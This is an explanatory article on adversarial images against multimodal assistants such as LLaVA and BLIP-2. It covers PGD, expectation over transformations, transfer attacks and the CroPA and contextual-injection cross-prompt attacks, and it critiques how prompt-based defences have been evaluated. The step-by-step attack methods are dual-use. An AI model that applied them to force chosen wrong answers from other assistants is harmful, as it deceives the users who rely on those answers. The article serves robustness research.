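# Richer prompts and decomposed questions as a defence against adversarial images

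## How an altered image misleads an assistant, and what the prompt can change

A multimodal assistant is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and sort images into categories. The open models that researchers usually study join two separately trained parts: an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model, which writes the answer. As with older image classifiers, anyone who can compute how the output depends on the pixels can make the model err by changing the pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial image, and the user's text stays the same.

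The attacker alters only the image, so the text is a natural place to look for a defence. Several research groups report that assistants resist altered images better when the question is specific, the prompt describes the object, the model reasons in writing before it answers, or the system splits one question into several simpler ones. How well these measures work depends heavily on how much the attacker knew about the prompt when computing the image.

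### From pixels to an answer

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a photograph of two sheep from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The attack altered the photograph so that its encoding moved as far as possible from the encoding of the phrase "a photo of a sheep". When LLaVA, an open assistant, was shown the altered photograph, its first answers about it were completely wrong.

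Suppose a user asks LLaVA to name the main object in a photograph in a word or short phrase. The photograph first goes to LLaVA's image encoder, which comes from a model called CLIP. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching pictures and captions close together in a common space. CLIP can classify a picture on its own by encoding it along with phrases such as "a photo of a sheep" and "a photo of a dog", then choosing the phrase whose vector is most similar to the picture's. LLaVA uses only the image encoder. A projector, here a simple linear map, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, receives these vectors (the visual tokens) in a single sequence with the tokens of the question and writes its answer from that sequence.

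In LLaVA, the question enters only after the encoder has processed the image. The visual tokens for the sheep photograph are the same whether the user asks about the animals or the weather, so rewording the question cannot repair them. The prompt can still steer the language model towards visual information that the attack left more or less intact, or supply information that does not come from the image. Cui and colleagues saw hints of both effects. LLaVA still answered questions unrelated to the sheep, and after first getting the sheep wrong, it answered correctly about them once the prompt gave more context.

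BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP combine image and text differently from LLaVA, so results for LLaVA may not hold for them. Between the image encoder and the language model, they place a Q-former, a module with its own learned query vectors. Cui and colleagues describe it as blending image and text, and suspect that in these models the text can outweigh the image.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

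Write x for the clean image, t for the prompt, y for the correct answer and f for the assistant. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ, t), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The constraint means no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the problem more generally, with a second perturbation for the text that is zero when only the image is attacked. In a targeted attack, the attacker pushes the output towards a particular wrong answer instead of just away from y.

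Small changes to an image can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for CLIP on its own, a perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet photographs and from 83.9% to 0.7% on pictures of food.

The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
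2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, one round is

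xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where Proj is the clipping. Cui and colleagues ran 20 rounds with steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its clean value and always moves the same way hits the edge after four rounds, so most of the run goes into finding a better combination of ups and downs. Their "strong" setting used 40 rounds and a budget of 0.2, which is 51/255, and there the damage to the picture is plain to see.

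APGD is a variant of PGD that doesn't need a hand-picked step size. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works, without a preset budget. It maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖ over the altered image x′ and searches over the weight λ.

Cui and colleagues scored captions by whether they retrieved one of the image's own reference captions. LLaVA's score fell from 36.6% to 13.1% under PGD, but only to 33.0% under CW, so the CW result alone would make LLaVA look almost immune. As they configured it, CW gains nothing from pushing the encoder further once the encoder errs, so it probably left the language model with vectors only just past the point of error.

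### Encoder-only, end-to-end and transfer attacks

All of those images came from an encoder-only attack. Cui and colleagues took CLIP's similarity scores between the image and the candidate phrases, treated them as a classifier's output, and maximised the loss on the correct phrase. The attack used neither the language model nor the user's question, but it still severely degraded general descriptions. InstructBLIP's caption score fell from 37.8% to 1.9% under PGD.

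An end-to-end attack computes the gradient from the language model's answer back through the projector and encoder to the pixels. The function under attack then includes the prompt t, so the attacker can look for visual tokens that mislead the model on that specific question. This takes far more compute, often a prohibitive amount for models of this size according to Cui and colleagues. That is a fair reason for a research group to attack only the encoder, but it doesn't make a defence more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018)
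 argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that if one defence takes a second to attack and another takes ten, and both then fail equally, the slower one is no more robust.

When a defence consists of text, what an experiment can show depends on which of these two attacks it uses. An encoder-only attack cannot tailor images to the prompt. If a richer prompt raises accuracy on such images, the prompt may have made the assistant harder to fool, or the attack may have failed because the images weren't designed to counter that prompt, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

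In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot access the victim model's weights computes the altered image on a different model. Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), used freely available models such as CLIP as stand-ins. They picked a target sentence at random, had an image generator draw it, and altered a clean photograph until its encoding resembled that of the drawing, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. Then they asked the victim models what the image contained, always in the same words, and measured how similar each answer was to the target sentence.

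For BLIP, the similarity rose from 0.450 with the clean image to 0.755 with the altered one. For LLaVA, it barely rose, from 0.388 to 0.400. Zhao and colleagues then also let the attacker query the victim by adding small random changes to the image and estimating a gradient from how the answers shifted. This raised LLaVA's score to 0.542, which shows that the model was vulnerable and that the earlier images had transferred badly. Zhao and colleagues note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the stand-in is to the victim.

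### Four attackers

Jiang and colleagues sort attacks by access to the model. They list the work of Cui and colleagues and an attack that cuts a model's written reasoning short under full access, and transfer attacks under restricted access. This sorting is too coarse for text-based defences, because an attacker may have all the model's weights and still not know what the user will ask. The four attackers below differ in what they know about the text.

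| Attacker | Knows | Maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind | The image encoder or a stand-in for it, and nothing about the prompt | The encoder's loss on a chosen phrase, or the assistant's loss under a guessed prompt |
| Exact-prompt | The assistant and the exact wording of the prompt | L(f(x + δ, t), y) for that one t |
| Prompt-range | The assistant and the range of possible prompts, though not which one will come up | The average of L(f(x + δ, t), y) over that range |
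| Full-pipeline | Everything the system does: all its prompts, any text it generates along the way, and the rule for combining the answers | The loss on the final, combined answer |

Someone who posts an altered picture on a public web page is often a prompt-blind attacker, because strangers will ask about it in their own words. A filter that sends the same instruction with every uploaded image faces an exact-prompt attacker once someone leaks or guesses the instruction. If the operator then rewords the instruction at random, the attacker can still learn what the rewordings look like. Athalye and colleagues include this last case in their standard assumptions. Their attacker has the model and the defence, and knows the distribution of any random choice but not its outcome.

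The full-pipeline attacker matters for systems that ask the model several questions and merge the replies. Under a majority vote, one wrong reply out of five does no harm, so whether an attack fools the assistant on a single prompt shows little about whether it would fool the whole system. The attacker has to change the merged result. This can be easier than it sounds. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences for image classifiers often failed when only one or two of their components did.

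### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, using everything the stated assumptions allow them to know about it. Older adversarial images maximise the loss of the undefended system, and almost any change to the system, helpful or not, will move that maximum elsewhere. Testing a defence on these images can therefore show that they have stopped working, but not whether new ones are hard to find.

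Randomness is the most common obstacle. If the system crops the image or rewords the question differently each time, a gradient from one run fits that run only. The remedy is expectation over transformations, or EOT, which optimises for the average effect over the random choices. With r for the random choice and n draws of it,

∇E[f(x, r)] = E[∇f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · [∇f(x, r₁) + … + ∇f(x, rₙ)]

In EOT, the attacker draws n samples at every round of PGD, averages the gradients and steps in the average direction. EOT originally handled random transformations of the input image, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it works for any function with random parts. A prompt that the system picks at random is one such part, so EOT over prompts is the obvious method for the prompt-range attacker.

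Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break a defence by Xie and colleagues that rescaled and padded each image at random before classifying it. Xie and colleagues had tested the defence against an attack that used a small fixed set of paddings. They found that 32.8% of the images were still classified correctly, and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. EOT reduced that figure to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten. The earlier attack had overfitted to its few paddings. An attack on a handful of fixed prompts could overfit in the same way, and its failure on new wordings would then be weak evidence that the assistant is robust.

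Another obstacle for attackers is a step without a usable gradient. A pipeline has such a step if a model writes a description that is then fed back in as input, because words are discrete. Attackers of image classifiers have handled such steps for years. Athalye and colleagues run the real step on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, where the gradient is computed. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough for an attack.

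### The record of defences that fell

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were broken or missing, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote that later work quickly shows that most proposed defences were evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. They drew up a checklist of common mistakes.

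By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence against some adaptive attack of their own. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen such defences they examined. Three of these combined several models, which makes them the most similar to systems that combine several answers.

One system trained each of its networks on its own task and chose the class whose code of zeros and ones best fitted their outputs. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Much of that accuracy came from a numerical problem in the code, which took a logarithm twice and spoiled the attack's gradients. Fixing this, changing the loss and restarting the attack a few times brought accuracy below 5%.

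Another defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and attacked the average with plain PGD. They knew this was the wrong objective for a majority vote, which two networks can decide, but accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

The last of the three trained its networks to disagree with one another in a controlled way. Tramèr and colleagues cut its reported accuracy from 48% to 10% just by taking larger steps and running the attack for 250 rounds instead of 10. They then reduced it to zero by repeating the attack and adding a second type.

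These cases used separate networks, whereas an assistant that gets five questions about one picture runs the same encoder five times, so the comparison is only suggestive. The cases do show, however, that merging several answers does not protect a system by itself.

Language-model defences have since failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences, some of which consisted only of extra prompt text. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The attacks used text, not pixels, so they are more relevant to how defences are tested than to images.

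At least one defence held up in the 2018 study. Training a classifier on adversarial images generated during training kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its inventors' claims. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the ideas they broke may have merit in another form. Still, a high score against an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Some papers still rank defences by such scores. Fu and Zhang compare six defences for CLIP under the same 10-step PGD attack, and the best keeps 77.2% accuracy on pet photographs, where plain CLIP keeps 1.0%. That accuracy may hold against an attack designed around the defence, or it may fall as the 57% did.

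### Three checks for a weak attack

Often nobody has run a full adaptive attack on a defence, so readers have to judge it from the published numbers. They can check whether accuracy falls towards zero as the attacker's budget grows, as it should. The defence with the code of zeros and ones still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets the attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the object, so the attack must have missed changes that would have fooled the classifier.

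This check needs some care with assistants, because if the model can work out the answer from the question alone, changing the image won't lower its accuracy. The curve will then level off above zero even under a perfect attack. Running the same prompts with a blank image shows how much of the plateau comes from the text. When the answer does depend on the image, accuracy should fall to near zero even on yes-or-no questions, not to half, because a competent attacker pushes the model towards the wrong answer rather than just hiding the information needed for the right one.

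An attack with more information should also never do worse than one with less. The exact-prompt attacker can always submit the image that the prompt-blind attacker computed, so if the better-informed attack does less damage, its optimisation failed. Athalye and colleagues found such a failure when testing thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000) and so blocks the gradient. One version kept 80% accuracy when the attacker had access to the model itself, but only 67% against images computed on a different model. They recommend running many attacks and counting, for each image, the one that did the most harm.

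The remaining check is to run the attack on a defence already known to fail, which should not look strong under it. Thermometer encoding without extra training on adversarial images is again a useful case. At a budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 50% under the attack its designers built for it and 0% under the attack of Athalye and colleagues. A new defence that reports 50% under the designers' attack has therefore only matched one that offers no protection.

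## Questions about things the attack did not target

The idea that text can protect an assistant from an altered image comes largely from a contrast that Cui and colleagues found. Assistants' scores collapsed when they were asked to caption altered photographs, but their accuracy fell much less when they were asked specific questions about them.

They tested three assistants: LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both using the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and BLIP-2 with the language model Flan-T5 XXL. The encoder-only attacks targeted CLIP for LLaVA and a related model, EVA-CLIP, for the other two. These attacks used a normal budget of 8/255 and a strong one of 0.2.

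### Captions collapse, answers hold up better

For the caption test, Cui and colleagues averaged the encodings of each COCO photograph's five reference captions and altered the photograph to move its encoding away from that average. They then tested whether a search using the assistant's own caption retrieved one of those five.

Cui and colleagues also used five public question sets. VQA V2 has everyday questions about COCO photographs. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from school science, and they used only those with a picture. TextVQA has questions about writing in pictures, POPE has questions about whether a named object is present, and MME is a broad test scored in points. For VQA V2, the attack aimed at a phrase naming the main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". The other sets have no such labels, so the researchers had LLaVA describe each clean picture in one sentence and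 attacked the match between the picture and that sentence.

The table gives percentages for clean images, then for PGD at the normal and the strong budget.

| Test | LLaVA | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 36.58 / 13.10 / 3.76 | 32.34 / 1.40 / 0.10 | 37.82 / 1.90 / 0.18 |
| VQA V2 | 78.43 / 64.38 / 51.22 | 66.94 / 50.60 / 42.43 | 76.07 / 56.33 / 42.77 |
| ScienceQA | 71.59 / 68.77 / 64.75 | 74.71 / 69.71 / 63.06 | 45.08 / 40.66 / 39.67 |
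| TextVQA | 62.14 / 51.44 / 40.27 | 45.14 / 38.46 / 29.82 | 35.23 / 26.99 / 18.11 |
| POPE | 85.55 / 73.13 / 58.97 | 77.10 / 62.67 / 55.50 | 82.83 / 64.57 / 52.20 |

At the normal budget, InstructBLIP lost 95% of its caption score, while LLaVA lost 18% of its accuracy on VQA V2 and 4% on ScienceQA. LLaVA's MME score fell from 1,536 to 1,187 at the normal budget and to 927 at the strong budget. In their abstract, Cui and colleagues highlight ScienceQA, reporting drops of 8.10% for the assistants and 99.73% for the image encoders. They also write that every assistant lost less than 7% on ScienceQA at the normal budget, although InstructBLIP lost 10% by their own figures.

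### Two explanations, and a rival

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the attack pushes the image away from a description of it, so questions about things the description leaves out should be less affected. The second is that the text of the question helps the model, as the background passages in ScienceQA might.

The evidence for the mismatch is a set of sample answers and a breakdown by type of question. After a strong APGD attack on a photograph of an airplane, LLaVA described a psychedelic pattern with two Elmo figurines. It still answered correctly that the photograph was not taken at sunset and showed no seagull, but it gave the wrong colour for the plane, which was the object under attack.

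Cui and colleagues grouped the VQA V2 questions by their opening words. At the normal budget, all three assistants lost the most accuracy on questions such as "what animal", "what room" and "what color", and much less on questions that open with "is", "has" or "can". The researchers think these yes-or-no questions are mostly about the surroundings of the main object. They also say the questions need more complex reasoning, which would make the smaller drop in accuracy odd.

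However, the assistant may be answering without using the picture. "No" is a good guess when someone asks whether a photograph shows a seagull. Cui and colleagues themselves suspect that LLaVA guessed when it said a cow was lying down because it was "resting". Asked how you can tell that a location is tropical, all three assistants mentioned palm trees. LLaVA also called a white cockatoo white after mistaking it for a human. A mismatch can't explain that answer, because the attack targeted the bird. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a similar question from another benchmark, about the colour of a sidewalk, for which grey is the best guess without a picture.

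### How much of ScienceQA needs the picture

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to find the answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that the same version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.2% with the pictures and 66.5% without them. The first score is close to the 71.59% that Cui and colleagues measured.

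Removing the picture therefore lowers LLaVA's score by 5.7 points, a relative drop of 7.9%. Cui and colleagues present a drop of about this size as remarkable resilience. Normal PGD lowered the score by 2.8 points, roughly half of what LLaVA would lose with no picture. Strong PGD lowered it by 6.8 points, so LLaVA probably did slightly worse with the altered picture than it would have done with none.

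BLIP-2 looks much the same. *MM-BigBench* (2023) tested BLIP-2's language model, Flan-T5 XXL, on ScienceQA without pictures and found that it scored only 6.7% lower than BLIP-2. Normal PGD lowered BLIP-2's accuracy by 5.0 points, which is also 6.7% of its clean score, and strong PGD lowered it by nearly 12 points.

*Learn to Explain* (2022), the paper that introduced ScienceQA, reports that random guessing gets 40.08% of the picture questions right. InstructBLIP scored 45.08% on clean images, only five points higher. Its score fell to 40.66% under normal PGD and 39.67% under strong PGD. The drop under normal PGD was 10% in relative terms, but it brought InstructBLIP almost to the level of guessing.

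*Learn to Explain* checked for this problem. A model that received only the question, without the answer options, scored 35.15% on the picture questions. The paper takes such near-chance results as a sign that the dataset is reliable. But adding the options raised the score to 50.37%, still without any picture, and language models have since become much better at school science. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* gave the questions to eight large language models without the pictures. For 57.2% of the questions, at least six of the eight models answered correctly.

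*MMICL* (2023) divided the 2,017 picture questions in the ScienceQA test set into 1,012 that a person would need the picture to answer and 1,005 that a person could answer without it. One question in the second group asks whether a strawberry poison frog or a Surinam horned frog is adapted to be camouflaged among dead leaves. If the attack could hurt only the questions that need the picture, LLaVA lost 5.6 points on those questions at the normal budget and 13.6 at the strong one, about twice the published losses.

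So the text keeps ScienceQA scores up mostly because it makes the picture unnecessary. This gives no reason to expect a longer question to help when the answer depends on the picture. Cui and colleagues tested added text more directly by putting a description of the object into the prompt.

### Correcting POPE for chance

Yes-or-no questions have a related problem, because an assistant that learns nothing from the picture will still be right about half the time. The exact share depends on the balance of correct answers in the test. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed POPE to be exactly balanced, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about equal numbers of present and absent objects. *RePOPE* (2025), a study of errors in POPE's labels, confirms that each of POPE's three versions has 500 photographs with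 six questions each, three answered "yes" and three "no". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) also reports 3,000 questions per version, split 50/50.

An assistant that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50%. Li and colleagues found models that came close to this. MultiModal-GPT, for example, answered "yes" for every object that was present and nearly every object that was absent, and scored 50.03%.

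To see how much of the useful accuracy an attack removes, let b be the score an assistant can reach without the picture. Then

share lost = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / (clean accuracy − b)

Under strong PGD, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell from 85.55% to 58.97%, which Cui and colleagues report as a 31% drop. Chance accuracy on POPE is 50%, so LLaVA's margin above chance shrank from 35.55 points to 8.97, a loss of about 75%.

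If LLaVA can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. Under this assumption, k was 71% before the attack and 18% after it.

| PGD on POPE | Reported drop, normal | Above-chance accuracy lost, normal | Reported drop, strong | Above-chance accuracy lost, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
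| LLaVA | 14% | 35% | 31% | 75% |
| BLIP-2 | 18% | 53% | 28% | 80% |
| InstructBLIP | 22% | 56% | 37% | 93% |

At the normal budget, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP lost more than half of their above-chance accuracy on POPE, where every question opens with "Is there" and asks about an object. These losses also count against the idea that yes-or-no questions are safe because they concern the surroundings.

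LLaVA scored higher on POPE under the strong APGD attack (65.00%) than under PGD (58.97%), even though APGD reduced CLIP's own accuracy to zero and PGD reduced it to 0.2%. On VQA V2, APGD did more damage, leaving LLaVA at 44.60% compared with 51.22% under PGD. The drop in the encoder's accuracy is thus only a rough guide to the drop in the assistant's. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, recommends counting the worse attack for each image, which would have lowered accuracy further on any test where the two attacks fooled the assistant on different questions.

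### Correcting VQA V2 for guessing

VQA V2 needs a different correction because it mixes yes-or-no questions with questions about numbers, colours, animals and other things. Goyal and colleagues, who created the dataset in 2017, trained a model on the questions alone. *Generating Question Relevant Captions to Aid Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that this model scored 67.01% on yes-or-no questions, 27.37% on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, and 44.26% overall.

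VQA V2 was an attempt to make guessing harder. In its predecessor, anyone who answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on those questions, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). The paper finds that the problem persists in VQA V2.

These scores offer another explanation for the breakdown by question type. Up-Down, a 2018 model that sees the pictures, scored 82.20% on yes-or-no questions and 56.26% on the "other" ones, which is 15 and 29 points higher than the question-only model. An attack that ruined the whole picture, harming the main object and its surroundings equally, would therefore lower scores on "what" questions by about twice as many points as on "is" questions. Cui and colleagues found this same pattern.

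Comparing VQA V2 with a question about the target itself is a fairer test of the mismatch. Cui and colleagues asked the assistants to name the main object in COCO photographs, after attacking the images in the same way as for VQA V2. If assistants do well on VQA V2 because many of its questions are about things the attack did not target, their accuracy should fall much more when they have to name the target. The next table compares the accuracy lost under normal PGD, first as a share of all accuracy and then as a share of the accuracy above the question-only score of 44.26%.

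| | VQA V2, all accuracy | VQA V2, above question-only score | Naming the main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 18% | 41% | 45% |
| BLIP-2 | 24% | 72% | 67% |
| InstructBLIP | 26% | 62% | 77% |

Without the correction, naming the main object looks two to three times as fragile as answering ordinary questions. The correction nearly closes this gap for LLaVA, reverses it for BLIP-2 and leaves a moderate gap for InstructBLIP.

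These figures are rough because the question-only score comes from an older model and a different portion of VQA V2, and nobody has published the three assistants' scores on these questions without the pictures. If LLaVA's score without pictures were ten points lower, its corrected loss would be 32% instead of 41%. The naming figures are not corrected for lucky guesses, and correcting them would raise them. So the mismatch may well account for part of the difference, but probably for much less than the published drops suggest.

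At the strong budget, answering from the question alone could account for nearly all the remaining accuracy. APGD reduced LLaVA's score on VQA V2 to 44.60%, almost exactly the question-only score, and PGD pushed both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP below it.

TextVQA is the best remaining support for the mismatch. People can rarely guess the words on a sign, and a one-sentence description of a picture often leaves them out, so the questions tend to ask about things the attack did not target. LLaVA's accuracy was 51.44% at the normal budget, down from 62.14%. But some evaluations of TextVQA include in the prompt words that a separate program has read from the clean picture. If this one did, LLaVA could have found many answers in the prompt.

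A direct test would alter two copies of each photograph, one to hide the sheep and one to hide the wall behind them, and ask about both objects on both copies. If the mismatch between attack and question matters, accuracy on each question should fall most on the copy altered to hide the object it asks about. Neither guessing nor the type of question could produce that result, because the wording is the same for both copies.

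The assistant should also be asked the same questions without the image. Some benchmark designers now do this routinely. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for multimodal assistants, removes the image but keeps the prompt and scoring the same. It also removes the question and keeps the image, to measure how much the answer options reveal about the correct answer. Cui and colleagues report neither control.

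### What the attacker knew

Of the four attackers described earlier, Cui and colleagues tested only the prompt-blind one. The POPE results fit this, because strong PGD left the assistants' accuracy between 52% and 59%, close to guessing, whereas an attacker who knew the question could have pushed it well below 50%.

The results are relevant to the common case of an altered picture on a public web page, but an attacker there could use stronger attacks than Cui and colleagues did. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used such attacks at the same 8/255 budget and found that assistants with the original CLIP encoder were severely vulnerable.

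Any protection from a mismatch also depends on what the attacker chose to target. An attacker who knows the question can target its subject, and one who doesn't can optimise a single image to mislead the assistant on many questions. Cui and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They put "robust" in quotation marks when they summarise the mismatch result, and they call for new attacks that are not tied to one task.

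## Images optimised against many prompts at once

Cui and colleagues computed their altered images without using any user's question, so many of the questions they then asked may have concerned things the attack had not affected. An attacker can remove much of this advantage for the defender with a cross-prompt attack, which optimises one image against many prompts in the hope that it will mislead the assistant whatever the user asks.

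A targeted cross-prompt attack must force the same chosen answer to every question, while an untargeted one only needs the answers to be wrong or, in some studies, merely different. Their success rates are therefore not comparable. For example, if a targeted attack aims for the answer "unknown" and the assistant calls a sheep a sofa, the attack has failed, but the user has received a wrong answer.

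### Adding up the loss over a set of prompts

The simplest method collects k prompts t₁ to tₖ that users might plausibly send, and looks for one change to the image that works for all of them. For a targeted attack with the chosen answer T, the attacker solves

minimise L(f(x + δ, t₁), T) + … + L(f(x + δ, tₖ), T) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the targeted version, the attacker minimises the sum, over many prompts, of a loss that measures how far the assistant is from writing the target text T. Minimising the sum is the same as minimising the average, so this is expectation over transformation (EOT) applied to prompts. In the untargeted version, the attacker raises the loss on the answer that the assistant gives for the clean image.

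*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on COCO photographs as a baseline for its own attack. The tests used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and OpenFlamingo, an open version of the Flamingo assistant. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice what Cui and colleagues normally used. The target was the word "unknown", which assistants rarely produce on their own, and an attack succeeded only if the output matched it exactly.

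When Luo and colleagues optimised the image for a single prompt, it produced "unknown" for 22% of the test prompts on Flamingo and 34% on BLIP-2. An unforeseen question therefore offers real protection against an attacker who prepared for only one. Optimising for ten prompts raised the rates to 62% and 71%. Adding more didn't help, and with a hundred prompts the rates were 60% and 69%.

### CroPA: a prompt that resists the image

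To get past this plateau, Luo and colleagues let the prompts change during the optimisation. Their method, CroPA (for Cross-Prompt Attack), runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image and a set of prompts. The language model reads each prompt as a sequence of vectors, which the attacker can adjust slightly, just like pixels.
2. Pick a prompt at random and move every pixel one step in the direction that makes the target answer more likely.
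3. After every N image steps, adjust the vectors of the current prompt in the direction that makes the target answer less likely. Each prompt keeps its adjustments for the next time it comes up.
4. Clip the image to the budget and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, keep the image and throw away all the changes to the prompts.

With η for the change to the prompt, the attack solves

min over δ, max over η: L(f(x + δ, t + η), T)

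The image has to succeed against a version of each prompt that is being optimised to counteract it. At test time the assistant receives ordinary prompts, which should be easier to overcome. For an untargeted attack the roles are reversed, so the image is optimised to raise the loss on the original answer and the prompt to lower it.

The adjusted vectors don't correspond to any text that a user could type. When Luo and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each one, they got the original prompt back. They think longer lists of written prompts cannot match CroPA because the adjusted vectors lie between words, where there are no written prompts. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the prompt vectors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

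The next table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced "unknown", averaged over all tasks.

| Prompts used in the attack | Flamingo, summed loss | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, summed loss | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

CroPA was also the stronger attack on InstructBLIP. The averages combine tasks with very different results, which the following table shows for attacks with ten prompts.

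| | General questions | Questions about that image | Classification | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, summed loss | 67 | 86 | 64 | 31 |
| Flamingo, CroPA | 92 | 98 | 70 | 34 |
| BLIP-2, summed loss | 68 | 81 | 68 | 67 |
| BLIP-2, CroPA | 86 | 90 | 82 | 84 |

CroPA succeeded most often on the questions about that image, which were taken from VQA V2. Specific questions gave no protection here, although they had seemed safer than caption requests under the encoder-only attack of Cui and colleagues. On Flamingo, caption requests were more resistant to CroPA.

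Still, many of Flamingo's captions may have been wrong without being exactly "unknown". In an example from a later paper on a rival attack, CroPA was supposed to make BLIP-2 answer "poison" about a photograph of a horse. The model wrote that the horse was eating the poison, which an exact-match rule would count as a failed attack.

CroPA's success rate also depends on the target text and the budget. On Flamingo it ranged from 45% for "I cannot answer" to 87% for "metaphor", and Luo and colleagues found that neither the length nor the meaning of the target explained the differences. Flamingo was much harder to control at a budget of 8/255, which Cui and colleagues called normal. With "unknown" as the target, CroPA then succeeded on 45% of prompts but only 3% of requests for a caption.

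In Luo and colleagues' untargeted tests, an image optimised for one prompt already changed 61% of the answers. CroPA changed 74% with ten prompts and 81% with a hundred. They counted any text that differed from the original output as a success, even a harmless rewording of a correct caption, so these rates are weak evidence of how many answers became wrong.

### How new the test prompts were

Luo and colleagues wrote the lists of prompts themselves, except for the VQA V2 questions. Their own prompts include "Any boats visible in the image?", "How many hats are being worn by people?" and "Create a headline for this image." Some are less direct, such as a request to name the supermarket aisle where the image would belong.

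The paper doesn't state whether the test prompts excluded the ones used in the attack. The lists contain a few hundred prompts, so ten repeats could account for only a few percentage points, but the overlap could be substantial when the attack uses a hundred. The ten-prompt figures are therefore more reliable evidence that the attack works on unseen questions.

Even the unseen prompts were similar to those used in the attack. Nearly all were a single short sentence, and none told the assistant what the picture contained. The results therefore cover only new prompts of a familiar kind, and don't show that the attack would succeed against every prompt.

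### Putting the target word into the context

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, suspected that cross-prompt attacks fail because the altered image keeps too much of its original content. A language model predicts a next word at every position in its input, including those that hold visual tokens. When they attacked a photograph of a cat to make the model answer "dog", the predictions at the visual tokens still favoured "cat", so a new question could get the model to answer "cat" again.

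Their Contextual-Injection Attack has a loss for each part of the sequence:

L = α · [β · L(visual) + (1 − β) · L(text)] + (1 − α) · L(answer)

The first term is low when the predictions at the visual positions are "dog", the second when the predictions at the text positions spell out a sentence such as "this image shows a dog", and the third when the answer is about a dog. Yang and colleagues set both α and β to 0.6, which gives the visual term a weight of 36%, the text term 24% and the answer term 40%. As before, the attacker changes only the image.

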